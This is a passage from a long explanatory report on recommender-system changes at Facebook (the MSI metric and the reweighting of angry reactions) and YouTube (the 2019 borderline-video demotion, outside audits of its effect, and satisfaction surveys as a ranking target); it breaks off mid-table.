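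Political parties told Facebook that they had responded to the change by posting more negative content. In an internal report from April 2019, researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

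These are the parties' own accounts, and it is easier to blame an algorithm than to admit to liking attacks. Still, parties in several countries described the same incentive, and some admitted to behaviour that made them look bad. Constella Intelligence, a risk protection firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period begins before MSI and includes a national crisis, so the rise cannot be attributed to the feed and is weaker evidence than the parties' accounts.

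Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. One memo did report that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and that users found them more meaningful. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, the heavy emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. Facebook had said it introduced the new feed to make people feel better, but the published accounts of the documents describe no test of whether it did.

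### Facebook's defence

When the Journal published its findings, Facebook mostly answered a broader accusation. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said its spokesman Andy Stone. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, said the newspaper's series contained "deliberate mischaracterizations" and attributed false motives to Facebook's leaders.

Facebook defended the change more fully to employees in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal memo from autumn 2021. The company said that research on well-being had "heavily driven" the change and that it had since refined its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric. It argued that everyone has a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, so a feed with more family in it will contain more of his posts. It also argued that American polarization began rising decades before social media existed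 and has fallen in some countries where many people use social media. It added that hate speech makes up only about 0.05% of what people see on Facebook.

The point about polarization is a good reply to people who blame Facebook for divided societies. But the company's own researchers had made a narrower claim, that the feed rewarded angry and misleading posts and so led publishers and parties to produce more of them. That could happen while a country's overall polarization stayed flat. The hate speech figure doesn't settle the question either, because a party's attack on an opponent or a baiting headline usually doesn't break the platform's rules. The rogue uncle example explains why family posts might be angrier, but not why BuzzFeed and Polish parties changed what they published.

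Some conservatives had the opposite complaint. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told the Journal that "healthy" was a cover for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos. He had noticed political videos doing worse as early as mid-2017, months before Facebook introduced MSI.

### How anger went from five points to zero

The best-documented repair concerns the angry reaction. Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, according to the Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and so showed a stronger response. But it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

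A staff member warned early on that favouring controversial posts could bring in more spam, abuse and clickbait. The angry reaction was also an ambiguous signal. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to tap it when they disliked something, but doing so led the recommender to show them more of it.

In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction in its feed ranking to four times that of a like. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality news, toxic posts and misinformation about politics and health. That April the company began demoting posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, though the documents do not make clear where the demotion applied or what it achieved.

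From July 2019 staff proposed giving emojis different weights. "Love" would keep its four points, while "angry", "wow" and "haha" would count for less. The main objection was that Facebook would be judging its users' emotions. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another argued that anger-provoking posts might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. At the last minute the company dropped a plan to apply the new weights worldwide.

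By 2020 Facebook had more evidence, including research showing that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. It first cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes. In September it announced internally that "angry" would count for nothing and "love" would count for two likes. Outside opinion played some part in the choice of number. According to a July proposal that Metz describes, staff consulted the communications department on whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. Haugen's disclosures did not force the change, because they came a year later.

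After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users were getting less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. According to one document, users were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus don't report how large the improvements were. At about the same time, Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 points each, so the change to the angry reaction may not explain all of the improvement.

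The Cato Institute objected to the Post's emphasis on anger, since people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. Facebook's weekly counts support this, with 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million angry ones. If every reaction earned four points, angry reactions supplied less than 2% of the points from these three sources. Anger therefore did not dominate the feed as a whole, but ranking compares individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on the posts that worried Facebook's researchers. The rarity of angry reactions may also explain why removing them did the company no measurable harm.

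High weights also weakened Facebook's attempts to demote harmful posts. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. A demotion that halved such a score would leave 500 million, still easily enough to put the post at the top of the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," a colleague wrote. Facebook also gave live video a weight of up to 600, which helped some low-quality videos go viral. It capped that weight at 60 only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

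### Why the comments still count

The launch weights show how much of a post's score remained after Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions. The table compares a post that gets 20 angry reactions and 10 long comments with one that gets 100 likes, all from friends. It assumes that a long comment kept its 30 points throughout. It gives two totals for the first post, one if all its interactions come from friends and one if they all come from strangers, whose interactions counted 0.3 times as much.

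| Weight of "angry" | Angry post, friends | Angry post, strangers | Post with 100 likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (launch, early 2018) | 400 | 120 | 100 |
| 4 (later in 2018) | 380 | 114 | 100 |
| 1.5 (2020) | 330 | 99 | 100 |
| 0 (from September 2020) | 300 | 90 | 100 |

When friends are arguing, the repair doesn't change the order. Their post loses a quarter of its points but still scores three times as high as the post with 100 likes, and four long comments would be enough to outrank that post. When strangers are arguing, the post with 100 likes moves ahead once the weight of "angry" drops to 1.5. The cuts therefore had the most effect on posts whose lead was already small, and the least on the long quarrels among friends that MSI rewarded most.

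These figures count what people did, but the feed uses predictions for each viewer. The arithmetic also leaves out demotions and the rest of the ranking score. Still, it shows why removing one emoji could not undo the incentive that Peretti and the Polish party described, which depended heavily on comments and reshares.

### The repair that stopped at politics and health

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Harmful posts could go viral this way before the company caught them. Researchers later focused on the downstream term, and early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

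The change relied on software to recognize civic and health posts, and in many countries the software did this badly. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook announcement, gives this as a reason for a further test. The month-long test would remove the downstream share term for all posts in most of the countries where Facebook saw the greatest risk of violence, excluding the United States. It would also slow posts that were spreading fast through reshares and demote posts that had passed through a chain of two or more reshares. All three measures had reduced misinformation in earlier work. Staff thought the measures were easier to defend because none required Facebook to judge what a post said.

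Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, took the idea of a wider change to Zuckerberg. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

At this point, Facebook's two reasons for MSI conflicted. Its researchers had already told managers that many of the points came from outrage, so a fall in MSI could hurt the company without hurting users. A repair that stopped angry arguments would lower MSI, and the company would record that success as a loss. Facebook faced a similar trade-off when it tested demoting posts that users considered bad for the world.

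The memo is one employee's account of a meeting, and Zuckerberg may also have worried about losing valuable conversations along with the angry ones. Still, the outcome fits the rest of the record. Facebook removed the angry reaction's weight everywhere once doing so appeared not to reduce activity. It limited the downstream repair to two subjects and a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, when going further risked lowering its main metric.

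In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The tests were part of a wider retreat from news and politics that *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines.

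### What remains of MSI

Facebook's parent company, Meta, began publishing lists of the predictions behind its feed in June 2023, with *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023). An undated Meta page on how Feed ranks posts from friends, groups and followed pages shows that much of MSI remained in use after the controversy. Feed's most-used predictions include how likely someone is to "meaningfully interact" with a post. The system also still predicts how many more comments or replies a post will get if the viewer comments on it or shares it, which is the downstream idea. The page doesn't say whether civic and health posts remain exempt.

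Since 2018, a predicted angry reaction has gone from earning a post five points to lowering its position. Meta has also added "spending time viewing" a post to its description of a meaningful interaction, alongside commenting, liking and sharing. Viewing alone can now contribute to the prediction, even though Facebook introduced MSI to favour interaction over passive viewing.

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists a different selection of predictions. Several estimate whether a person will scroll past a post or skip a video. Others estimate how strongly the person intends to engage with a particular friend or other connection, so the emphasis on relationships remains. The list does not mention angry reactions, "meaningful" interactions or downstream comments. But Meta says it includes only some of the significant predictions, so these omissions do not prove that Meta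 has dropped them. Neither page gives any weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much a long comment counts today compared with a like.

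## How far did YouTube's 2019 demotion cut borderline videos?

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of borderline videos and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. YouTube gave three examples: a phony miracle cure for a serious illness, the claim that the Earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about events such as 9/11. The change applied to less than 1% of the videos on the site and removed none of them. People could still find them through search, and a channel's subscribers might still see them among their recommendations.

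YouTube presented the change as routine maintenance. In the same announcement, it described a fix for people who had watched one snickerdoodle recipe and then got endless cookie videos. It did not mention the previous two years of criticism.

### Two years of warnings

Much of the criticism drew on the work of Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommender. The Guardian's *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (2018) described a program he wrote that searched for a phrase, opened a video and followed the "up next" suggestions through several layers with no viewing history. Responsible Intelligent Systems (2017), a Utrecht University project, reported some early results. After a search on whether the Earth is flat or round, 90% of the recommended videos promoted a flat Earth. After a video on climate change, 70% called climate change a hoax. These figures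 cover a few subjects that Chaslot picked, so they are weak evidence of what a typical viewer saw.

In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci brought the charge to a wider audience in the New York Times article *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*. She argued that the recommender seemed to favour content more extreme than what a viewer had started with, but conceded that "good data is hard to come by" because Google was reluctant to share it.

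YouTube also drew criticism that spring over the "crisis actors" video about the Parkland school shooting. Susan Wojcicki responded with text boxes from sites such as Wikipedia, which would appear below videos that questioned well-established facts, according to the Bloomberg investigation in the Daily Herald. The boxes gave viewers more information but did not change how YouTube ranked videos.

YouTube employees had raised concerns for years. Some tracked how common and popular toxic videos were to show managers the scale of the problem, according to Engadget's *YouTube execs reportedly shrugged off warnings about toxic videos* (2019). The Week's *YouTube ignored warnings about toxic content as it pursued higher engagement* reports that they kept getting the same basic answer, "Don't rock the boat". The public learned of these warnings, and of the similar proposal that YouTube had rejected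 by 2016, only in April 2019, so their disclosure cannot have prompted the January change.

YouTube had tools for demoting videos before 2019. It had used classifiers to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations since 2011. In 2017 it limited recommendations, comments and sharing for supremacist videos, and Google reported that their views fell by 80% on average.

Advertisers gave YouTube a commercial reason to act. The company said in 2021 that many of them opt out of appearing beside borderline videos, so each view of one is a lost chance to earn money. It also said that such videos create distrust among advertisers, the press and policy makers. YouTube has not said which of these pressures mattered most. The timing suggests it was public criticism, since the company rejected the idea when its staff proposed it but adopted it within a year of the articles in the Guardian and the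 New York Times.

### From a rater's opinion to a lower rank

The demotion begins with outside evaluators, whom YouTube pays to assess videos using the public guidelines that Google wrote for rating search results. They work separately from the reviewers who enforce the site's rules, according to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*. Each video gets up to nine opinions. On some critical subjects, YouTube requires certified experts, such as doctors for videos about medical treatments.

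Evaluators judge whether a video is borderline by considering whether it is inaccurate, misleading, deceptive, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. YouTube combines their answers into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation. Evaluators also answer separate questions about authority, including the speaker's reputation and the expertise the subject requires. On news and information topics, a high authority score raises a video's ranking.

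People can rate only a tiny fraction of what users upload, so YouTube trains a classifier to predict how they would rate the rest. By late 2019 its models were reviewing hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. When the classifier marks a video as borderline, the recommender lowers its ranking score by an amount YouTube has not published. Apart from this exception, YouTube kept the recommender's main target, so it still favours videos it predicts will keep each viewer watching or satisfy them. A misleading video that falls just outside the borderline category keeps its full score.

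This also bears on YouTube's claim that borderline videos are not, on average, more engaging than others. The company points out that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than round-Earth videos. But a recommender matches each video to the few people likely to watch it, not to the average viewer. YouTube had recommendations to demote only because its recommender was already matching borderline videos to those people.

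### What fell by 70%

In its first published result, in June 2019, YouTube said that views of borderline videos from recommendations had dropped by more than 50% in the United States. In December, its *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* credited more than 30 changes since January with an average drop of 70% in watch time, again in the United States. According to a footnote, YouTube compared the 28 days from 17 September to 14 October with the time when it first took action in January.

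The December figure covers only "non-subscribed recommendations", meaning recommendations of videos from channels the viewer does not subscribe to. The Washington Post left out that qualification in an article that the South China Morning Post reprinted as *What's happened to those conspiracy theory videos on YouTube?* It reported that YouTube had cut the average time American viewers spent on borderline videos by 70%, a much broader claim than the company had made. The article did note that YouTube gave no underlying hours or global figures, and that many people who watch such videos subscribe to the channels that make them.

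The effect on all borderline viewing depends on how much of it used to come through these recommendations. If that share was s, and viewing by every other route stayed the same, then:

fall in total borderline viewing = 0.7 × s

| Share from non-subscribed recommendations before (invented) | Fall in total viewing | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 7% |
| 50% | 35% | 23% |
| 77% | 54% | 50% |

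YouTube has not published the share of borderline viewing that came from recommendations. In 2021 it wrote that borderline content now got most of its views from sources other than recommendations. The last row shows that this could be true even if recommendations had once supplied three-quarters of the viewing.

An older study by Homa Hosseinmardi and others, which examined the browsing histories of more than 300,000 people, gives a rough idea of the real share. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) reports that 8.5% of views of extreme videos came from homepage recommendations and 31.8% from recommendations beside other videos, or about 40% in total. If borderline videos reached people in the same way, a 70% cut would have reduced total viewing by about 28%, or by less if subscribers accounted for some of those views. The longer-term effect could be larger,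 because people who never come across a channel don't subscribe to it. It could also be smaller, if viewers who no longer got the videos on their homepage went looking for them.

In 2021 YouTube also said it wanted views of borderline content from recommendations to stay below 0.5% of all views, which is still five million in every billion. In a fact sheet, it applied the goal only to non-subscribed recommendations and warned that consumption might "go up and down". The goal may not have demanded much, because in December 2019 YouTube had already said that borderline content from every source made up "a fraction of 1%" of what Americans watched, less than meditation videos did.

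YouTube extended the demotion beyond the United States, first to other English-speaking countries, then to Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain, and to every market by March 2021.

### Conspiracy videos, counted from outside

*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) provides the most direct outside check. Chaslot is the former engineer whose program had fuelled the criticism. The researchers collected more than 8 million recommendations between October 2018 and February 2020. Each day they took the newest video from more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested next. They used no identifying cookies, so the recommendations weren't based on a viewer's history. Their data are therefore a fair match for YouTube's "non-subscribed" category, though they counted recommendations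 rather than hours watched.

Their own classifier then used each video's transcript, title, description, tags and comments to estimate how likely the video was to be conspiratorial. They tested it on 340 videos they had labelled by hand. About 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it caught 86% of the conspiratorial videos in the set.

At the end of 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations were for conspiracy videos. The share fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3% in early June, about 70% below its peak. Faddoul and colleagues call their results mostly consistent with YouTube's figures, but they describe a "conspiracy boom" in the months before the announcement. YouTube measured its progress from January, just after that peak, so some of the fall might have happened without the demotion.

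A second measure is less favorable to YouTube. Faddoul and colleagues weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared beside, because recommendations beside popular videos reach more people. This weighted share began rising again after May 2019, and by February 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

YouTube's published figure improved between June and December 2019, while this outside measure got worse. A shift between channels may explain part of the difference. Ten channels that had accounted for more than 20% of conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 later made up less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. In its December post, YouTube lists Fox News among the authoritative sources it promotes. If YouTube trusts a channel, it may not demote a conspiratorial video there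 or count it in the published figure.

The classifier's mistakes may also explain some of the shift. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, reused the 6,752 videos the classifier had flagged and found 28 from mainstream news outlets. Most of these were about UFOs, and one was titled "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens".

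Faddoul and colleagues suggest three other possible causes of the rebound. Creators may have learned to get around the demotion, YouTube may have replaced manual work with a less accurate automatic process, or it may have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell or users complained. They could not tell which was right.

Few of the remaining conspiracy recommendations concerned miracle cures, the flat Earth or 9/11, the three subjects YouTube had named in January. The study also found no recommended conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus, though many were on the site. YouTube still recommended videos about QAnon, end-times prophecies and secret alien contacts. Faddoul and colleagues concluded that the choice of what to demote was "a question of policy more than technology".

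Recommendations of some political channels fell sooner and more steeply. Buntain and colleagues cite a Queensland University of Technology report on the "Alternative Influence Network", a list of politically extreme channels. These channels supplied 7.8% of recommendations in the first two weeks of February 2019 and 0.4% in the two weeks after 15 February. The difference in timing would make sense if YouTube was making dozens of separate changes.

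### Links on Twitter and Reddit

A video that YouTube stops recommending can still spread on other sites. To see whether it did, Buntain and colleagues looked for YouTube links in 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit submissions from the four months on either side of the January announcement. They used a statistical model to predict from the earlier trend what would have happened without the change, and used links to mainstream news as a comparison.

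The flagged conspiracy videos' share of all YouTube links fell by 21% on Twitter and 41% on Reddit. The politically extreme channels' share fell by 5% on Twitter and 19% on Reddit. Both groups fell further below the predicted trend as the months passed, while mainstream news gained.

The result for conspiracy videos is weaker than it looks because Faddoul and colleagues' list included only videos that YouTube had recommended often. Once YouTube demoted conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could enter the list, so links to listed videos could fall even if people shared as many conspiracy videos as before. The result for extreme political channels is better evidence because Buntain and colleagues gathered those channels' videos whether or not YouTube had recommended them.

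They did the same for 80 channels that specialized in conspiracy theories, but links to these channels' videos rose by about 16% on Reddit after the announcement and did not change significantly on Twitter. The channels may have switched to milder material, and some had deleted flagged videos or made them private. More worryingly, Buntain and colleagues suggest that because the recommender has to replace any video it drops, the nearest substitute for a demoted conspiracy video may be a tamer one from the same channel.

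### Who still watched extreme channels

Links and recommendations are only indirect evidence of what people watch. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) observed viewing directly in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record the YouTube videos they opened and the recommendations beside them. The researchers used expert lists to identify 290 "extremist" channels, such as David Duke's, and 322 "alternative" ones that present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The most prominent alternative channel was Joe Rogan's.

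About 15% of participants opened at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% opened one from an extremist channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Viewers had tended to express hostility towards women and resentment towards Black people in a survey two years earlier.

People who subscribed to the channel they were watching accounted for 61% of views of alternative channels and 55% of views of extremist ones. Including people who subscribed to a different channel of the same type raises those figures to 93% and 85%. YouTube's 70% figure leaves out recommendations to people who subscribe to the channel in question, so it excludes much of the audience that worried critics most.

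Chen and colleagues also tested for "rabbit holes", the popular name for paths of recommendations that lead people to ever more extreme videos. They counted cases where a person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel that was more extreme than the one they were watching, and was not subscribed to that channel or any other of its type. This happened at least once to 3% of participants and accounted for 0.01% of video visits.

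We would expect this result if the demotion had worked, but the study started eighteen months after the change and has no earlier data for comparison. Chen and colleagues say the change may explain their result. They also note that the people most open to such videos may have already found them and subscribed before 2019.

People who already watched alternative channels still got much more one-sided recommendations. On videos from those channels, 48% of recommendations led to another alternative channel, while recommendations of alternative or extremist channels were very rare on mainstream news videos.

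### Were recommendations leading people there at all?

The demotion could only have reduced harm that recommendations were causing, and researchers disagree about how much that was. Haroon and colleagues review two early audits that used accounts with no viewing history. The first found that about 5% of recommended paths led from moderate to extreme channels, while the second found 16%. The first study also analysed comments and found that many people had moved from moderate channels to extreme ones. But the large study of browsing histories found that, on average, people did not watch more radical content as the months passed or as a session went on, and that those who watched it also tended to visit similar websites.

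An account with no history can't show what YouTube recommends to someone based on their past viewing, and a browsing history records what someone opened but not what YouTube offered them. Chen and colleagues were the first to record both what real users were offered and what they opened, but by then YouTube had changed the system. Outsiders therefore can't establish how often the old recommender drew people towards extreme videos, or how much the demotion reduced that influence.

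Later experiments tested the recommender after the 2019 change. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used the 2021 and 2022 viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three picked only from YouTube's recommendations.

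The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences, "at least since the algorithm changes that YouTube implemented in 2019".

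The experiment can't show whether the recommender was already harmless before 2019 or YouTube made it so. It also can't show what the real people would have watched without a recommender, because they had chosen some of their videos from recommendations. It does show that passively accepting YouTube's suggestions led to milder viewing than these people's own choices.

Another large audit, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), was less reassuring. It used 100,000 automated accounts trained on political videos from very left to very right. Each account watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds per video, and then followed the "up next" suggestions for up to 20 steps. The share of recommendations from radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels rose from 1.2% at the first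 step to 2.5% at the tenth. While following the suggestions, 36% of all accounts and 32% of those trained on centrist videos were recommended at least one such channel.

The two percentages are consistent, because a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one encounter. Real people rarely accept 20 suggestions in a row, so fewer of them would come across these channels this way. The list of problematic channels was also broad. It included categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", and much of what those channels post would not count as borderline.

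The team's main claim in its 2022 preprint was that recommendations led users, especially those on the right, to "increasingly radical content". The published version reported no meaningful increase in how extreme the videos were. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), the average for very right-wing accounts rose only from 0.77 to 0.79.

The results of Haroon and Hosseinmardi are compatible. A recommender can offer a far-right viewer milder videos than the viewer would have picked and still occasionally show a conspiracy channel to someone who never asked for one. The milder recommendations suggest that the recommender was not the main cause of heavy viewing of extreme videos after 2019, while the occasional conspiracy channels suggest that the demotion still let a few such recommendations through.

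Newer research has mostly covered the broader question of what shapes recommendations. *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms* (2025) reports that audits of conspiracy content find filter bubbles, in which people keep getting more of the same. These form through recommendations and watch history, with little influence from personal attributes. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, tested whether reading on other sites also affects recommendations. They sent automated accounts to articles that fact-checkers had labelled as misinformation. In a browser that allowed tracking, YouTube's recommendations afterwards resembled known false claims slightly more, by 0.0134 on a similarity scale that goes up to 1, but there was no such increase in a browser that blocked tracking. The test was preliminary and the effect tiny,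 but it suggests that audits limited to YouTube may miss one influence on what it recommends.

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, studied changes in people rather than in recommendations. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about their willingness to support groups that break the law or use violence for a cause. They then compared the viewing of 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with that of 286 whose views had stayed about the same. The videos the first group watched contained 13% more language of grievance and 7% more anger, but the group's exposure to both fell over the year. What channels produced tended to drive what people watched more than the reverse. The study did not isolate the effect of recommendations, but it suggests that a demotion matters partly through what it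 encourages creators to make.

A French audit shows how narrow the 2019 demotion was. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 12,000 automated sessions in YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. The accounts had no history, and each watched five videos in a row. Among political figures, the far left and far right were disproportionately visible, while newspapers and radio stations fared badly. YouTube had already been demoting borderline videos in France for some time. But a speech by a far-right or far-left candidate usually breaks no rule and need not be borderline, so its reach still depends on the ordinary ranking.

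### Who decides what is borderline?

None of these studies measures exactly what YouTube measured. Faddoul and colleagues counted conspiracy videos, Chen and colleagues used expert lists of channels, and Haroon and colleagues combined lists from earlier research. They had to use substitutes because YouTube doesn't disclose which videos it has demoted. The company defined borderline content, trained the classifier, and chose the period and the kind of viewing to report. Outsiders can judge whether the 70% figure is plausible but can't reproduce it.

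Even if YouTube counted honestly, it could overstate the fall because its classifier may miss some borderline videos. Suppose people spend 100 hours watching videos from non-subscribed recommendations that evaluators would call borderline, but the classifier recognizes only 60 of those hours. Cutting those 60 hours by 70% removes 42 hours. If YouTube measures the result with the same classifier, it will report a 70% fall when the true fall is 42%. YouTube has not said how it accounts for videos the classifier misses.

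The borderline category also changed while YouTube was measuring it. In June 2019 the company banned videos that claim one group is superior in order to justify discrimination, and videos that deny events such as the Holocaust or the Sandy Hook school shooting. Some of these may have counted as borderline in January. If YouTube had deleted them by the autumn, their lost watch time would be included in the 70% drop even though demotion did not cause it.

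Buntain and colleagues point out that creators whose videos YouTube demotes have no way of knowing it and so cannot appeal. The public has to trust that YouTube doesn't also demote legitimate videos that threaten its business, such as calls to regulate online advertising. YouTube could reply that a public list of demoted videos would teach creators how to stay just outside the category, and that outside evaluators judge videos under published guidelines. But outsiders can't tell from the guidelines how the classifier applies them to a particular video. Independent researchers could check a confidential sample of demoted videos without YouTube publishing a list. In December 2019 YouTube said it was "exploring options" for bringing in outside researchers to study its systems.

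## Can survey answers replace engagement as the target?

YouTube's demotion of borderline videos did not change its main target, but the company had already been altering that target for several years. Jim McFadden, an engineer there since 2011, watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and thought it was very good, but noticed that "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this", as he told Reuters. He also worried that too many people thought of their nightly hours of sports highlights, comedy clips and make-up tutorials as a waste, and YouTube decided to ask viewers what they thought.

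### When did YouTube start asking?

YouTube's managers and staff have given three different dates for the move to satisfaction. Wojcicki wrote that the company began to factor in satisfaction as early as 2015. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that YouTube changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". The Reuters report, which Arab News carried in late 2017, described a survey-based feature added that January.

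The last two dates probably refer to different steps. The 2016 change drew on several signals, including surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The narrower January 2017 feature used survey answers to predict which videos a person would rank among the best they had watched recently. It put less emphasis on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which people press for varying reasons. McFadden said the prediction tool had matured by 2016, so the groundwork may date from that year and the launch from the next. YouTube has not published a timeline that would confirm this.

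None of these dates marks a clean switch like the one from clicks to watch time in March 2012. In late 2017 Reuters still described maximizing viewing time as YouTube's chief goal. In April 2019 Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had added two internal metrics in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which already influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators, although the company had not finished defining it. By 2021 YouTube had publicly defined a similar metric, called valued watch time.

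According to McFadden, viewers' regret, a flaw in the product, prompted the surveys. Advertisers began boycotting YouTube in March 2017, two months after the survey feature arrived, so the boycott can't have prompted the feature. But the boycott may well have encouraged the later work on "quality", which Bergen and Shaw say was meant to favour videos that advertisers and the wider public would find more acceptable.

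### How valued watch time works

In 2017 YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its 1.5 billion users, though Reuters did not report how many answered. One version offered five answers about a video from the past week, from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". By 2021 the survey used stars, and YouTube counted watch time as valued only if the user gave the video four or five. It also asked users who gave very low or high ratings for their reason, for example whether the video was inspirational or meaningful.

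For the great majority of views, which nobody rates, YouTube needs a prediction. It has not published a formula, but the definition suggests this one:

expected valued watch time = expected minutes watched × Pr(rating of four or five stars)

This measure is blunt because the cutoff treats three stars the same as one, and five the same as four. It also still depends on watch time. Suppose viewers watch both of Goodrow's bow-tie videos, the one-minute lesson and the ten-minute comic one, to the end. If all of them give the lesson five stars and only half give the comic video four or more, the lesson averages one valued minute per view and the comic video averages five. The longer video still scores higher, so survey answers used this way adjust watch time but do not replace it.

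Comparing these predictions with the survey answers that YouTube holds back from training shows how far to trust them. If the model predicts that 70% of a group of views will earn a high rating, but only 50% do in the held-back answers, it is overestimating satisfaction and needs correcting.

The answers also help YouTube interpret behaviour. In YouTube's example, a person shares every video they watch, including those they rate at one or two stars, so the system learns to give their shares little weight. A few survey answers can therefore change how the recommender uses a much larger record of clicks and shares.

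### Who decides how much satisfaction counts?

The YouTube ranker that Zhao and colleagues described in 2019 sorts its predictions into two groups. Clicks and time spent watching belong to engagement. Likes, dismissals and ratings belong to satisfaction. The engineers do not print the formula that combines them, but a common form of weighted multiplication raises each prediction to a power. With only two predictions, it would be:

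score = (expected minutes)ᵃ × (expected rating)ᵇ

Suppose the model predicts that a viewer will watch a film for 10 minutes and rate it 3, and watch a lesson for 6 minutes and rate it 4.5. If the exponents on watch time (a) and rating (b) are both 1, the film scores 10 × 3 = 30 and the lesson scores 6 × 4.5 = 27. If engineers raise b to 2, the film scores 10 × 3² = 90 and the lesson scores 6 × 4.5² = 121.5. The lesson now ranks first, even though the predictions haven't changed.

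The engineers who set these weights aimed for the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. When the two conflict, no single result is best, so someone has to decide how many minutes of viewing a higher rating is worth. The company can't settle that by surveying viewers.

Better predictions can improve both engagement and survey ratings. In a live test, YouTube tried a neural network that let each prediction draw on eight shared sub-networks in different proportions. Compared with a smaller standard network, it increased time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and improved survey ratings by 3.07%. A standard network as large as the new one improved them by only 0.1% and 1.89%. But the test compared ways of making predictions, so it didn't measure what YouTube would lose by giving satisfaction more weight.

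### Who answers, and who is satisfied?

Zhao and colleagues note that asking people directly costs too much to supply training data on the scale of clicks. Researchers still want survey answers because of their quality. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), which calls these answers "sparse yet high-value", reviews earlier work, some of it from Google, in which questionnaires matched people's preferences better than their behaviour did.

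Having few survey answers is a bigger problem if the people who answer differ from those who don't. The table shows invented figures for a video with 1,000 viewers, in which fans are ten times as likely as casual viewers to answer a survey.

| | Fans | Casual viewers | Everyone |
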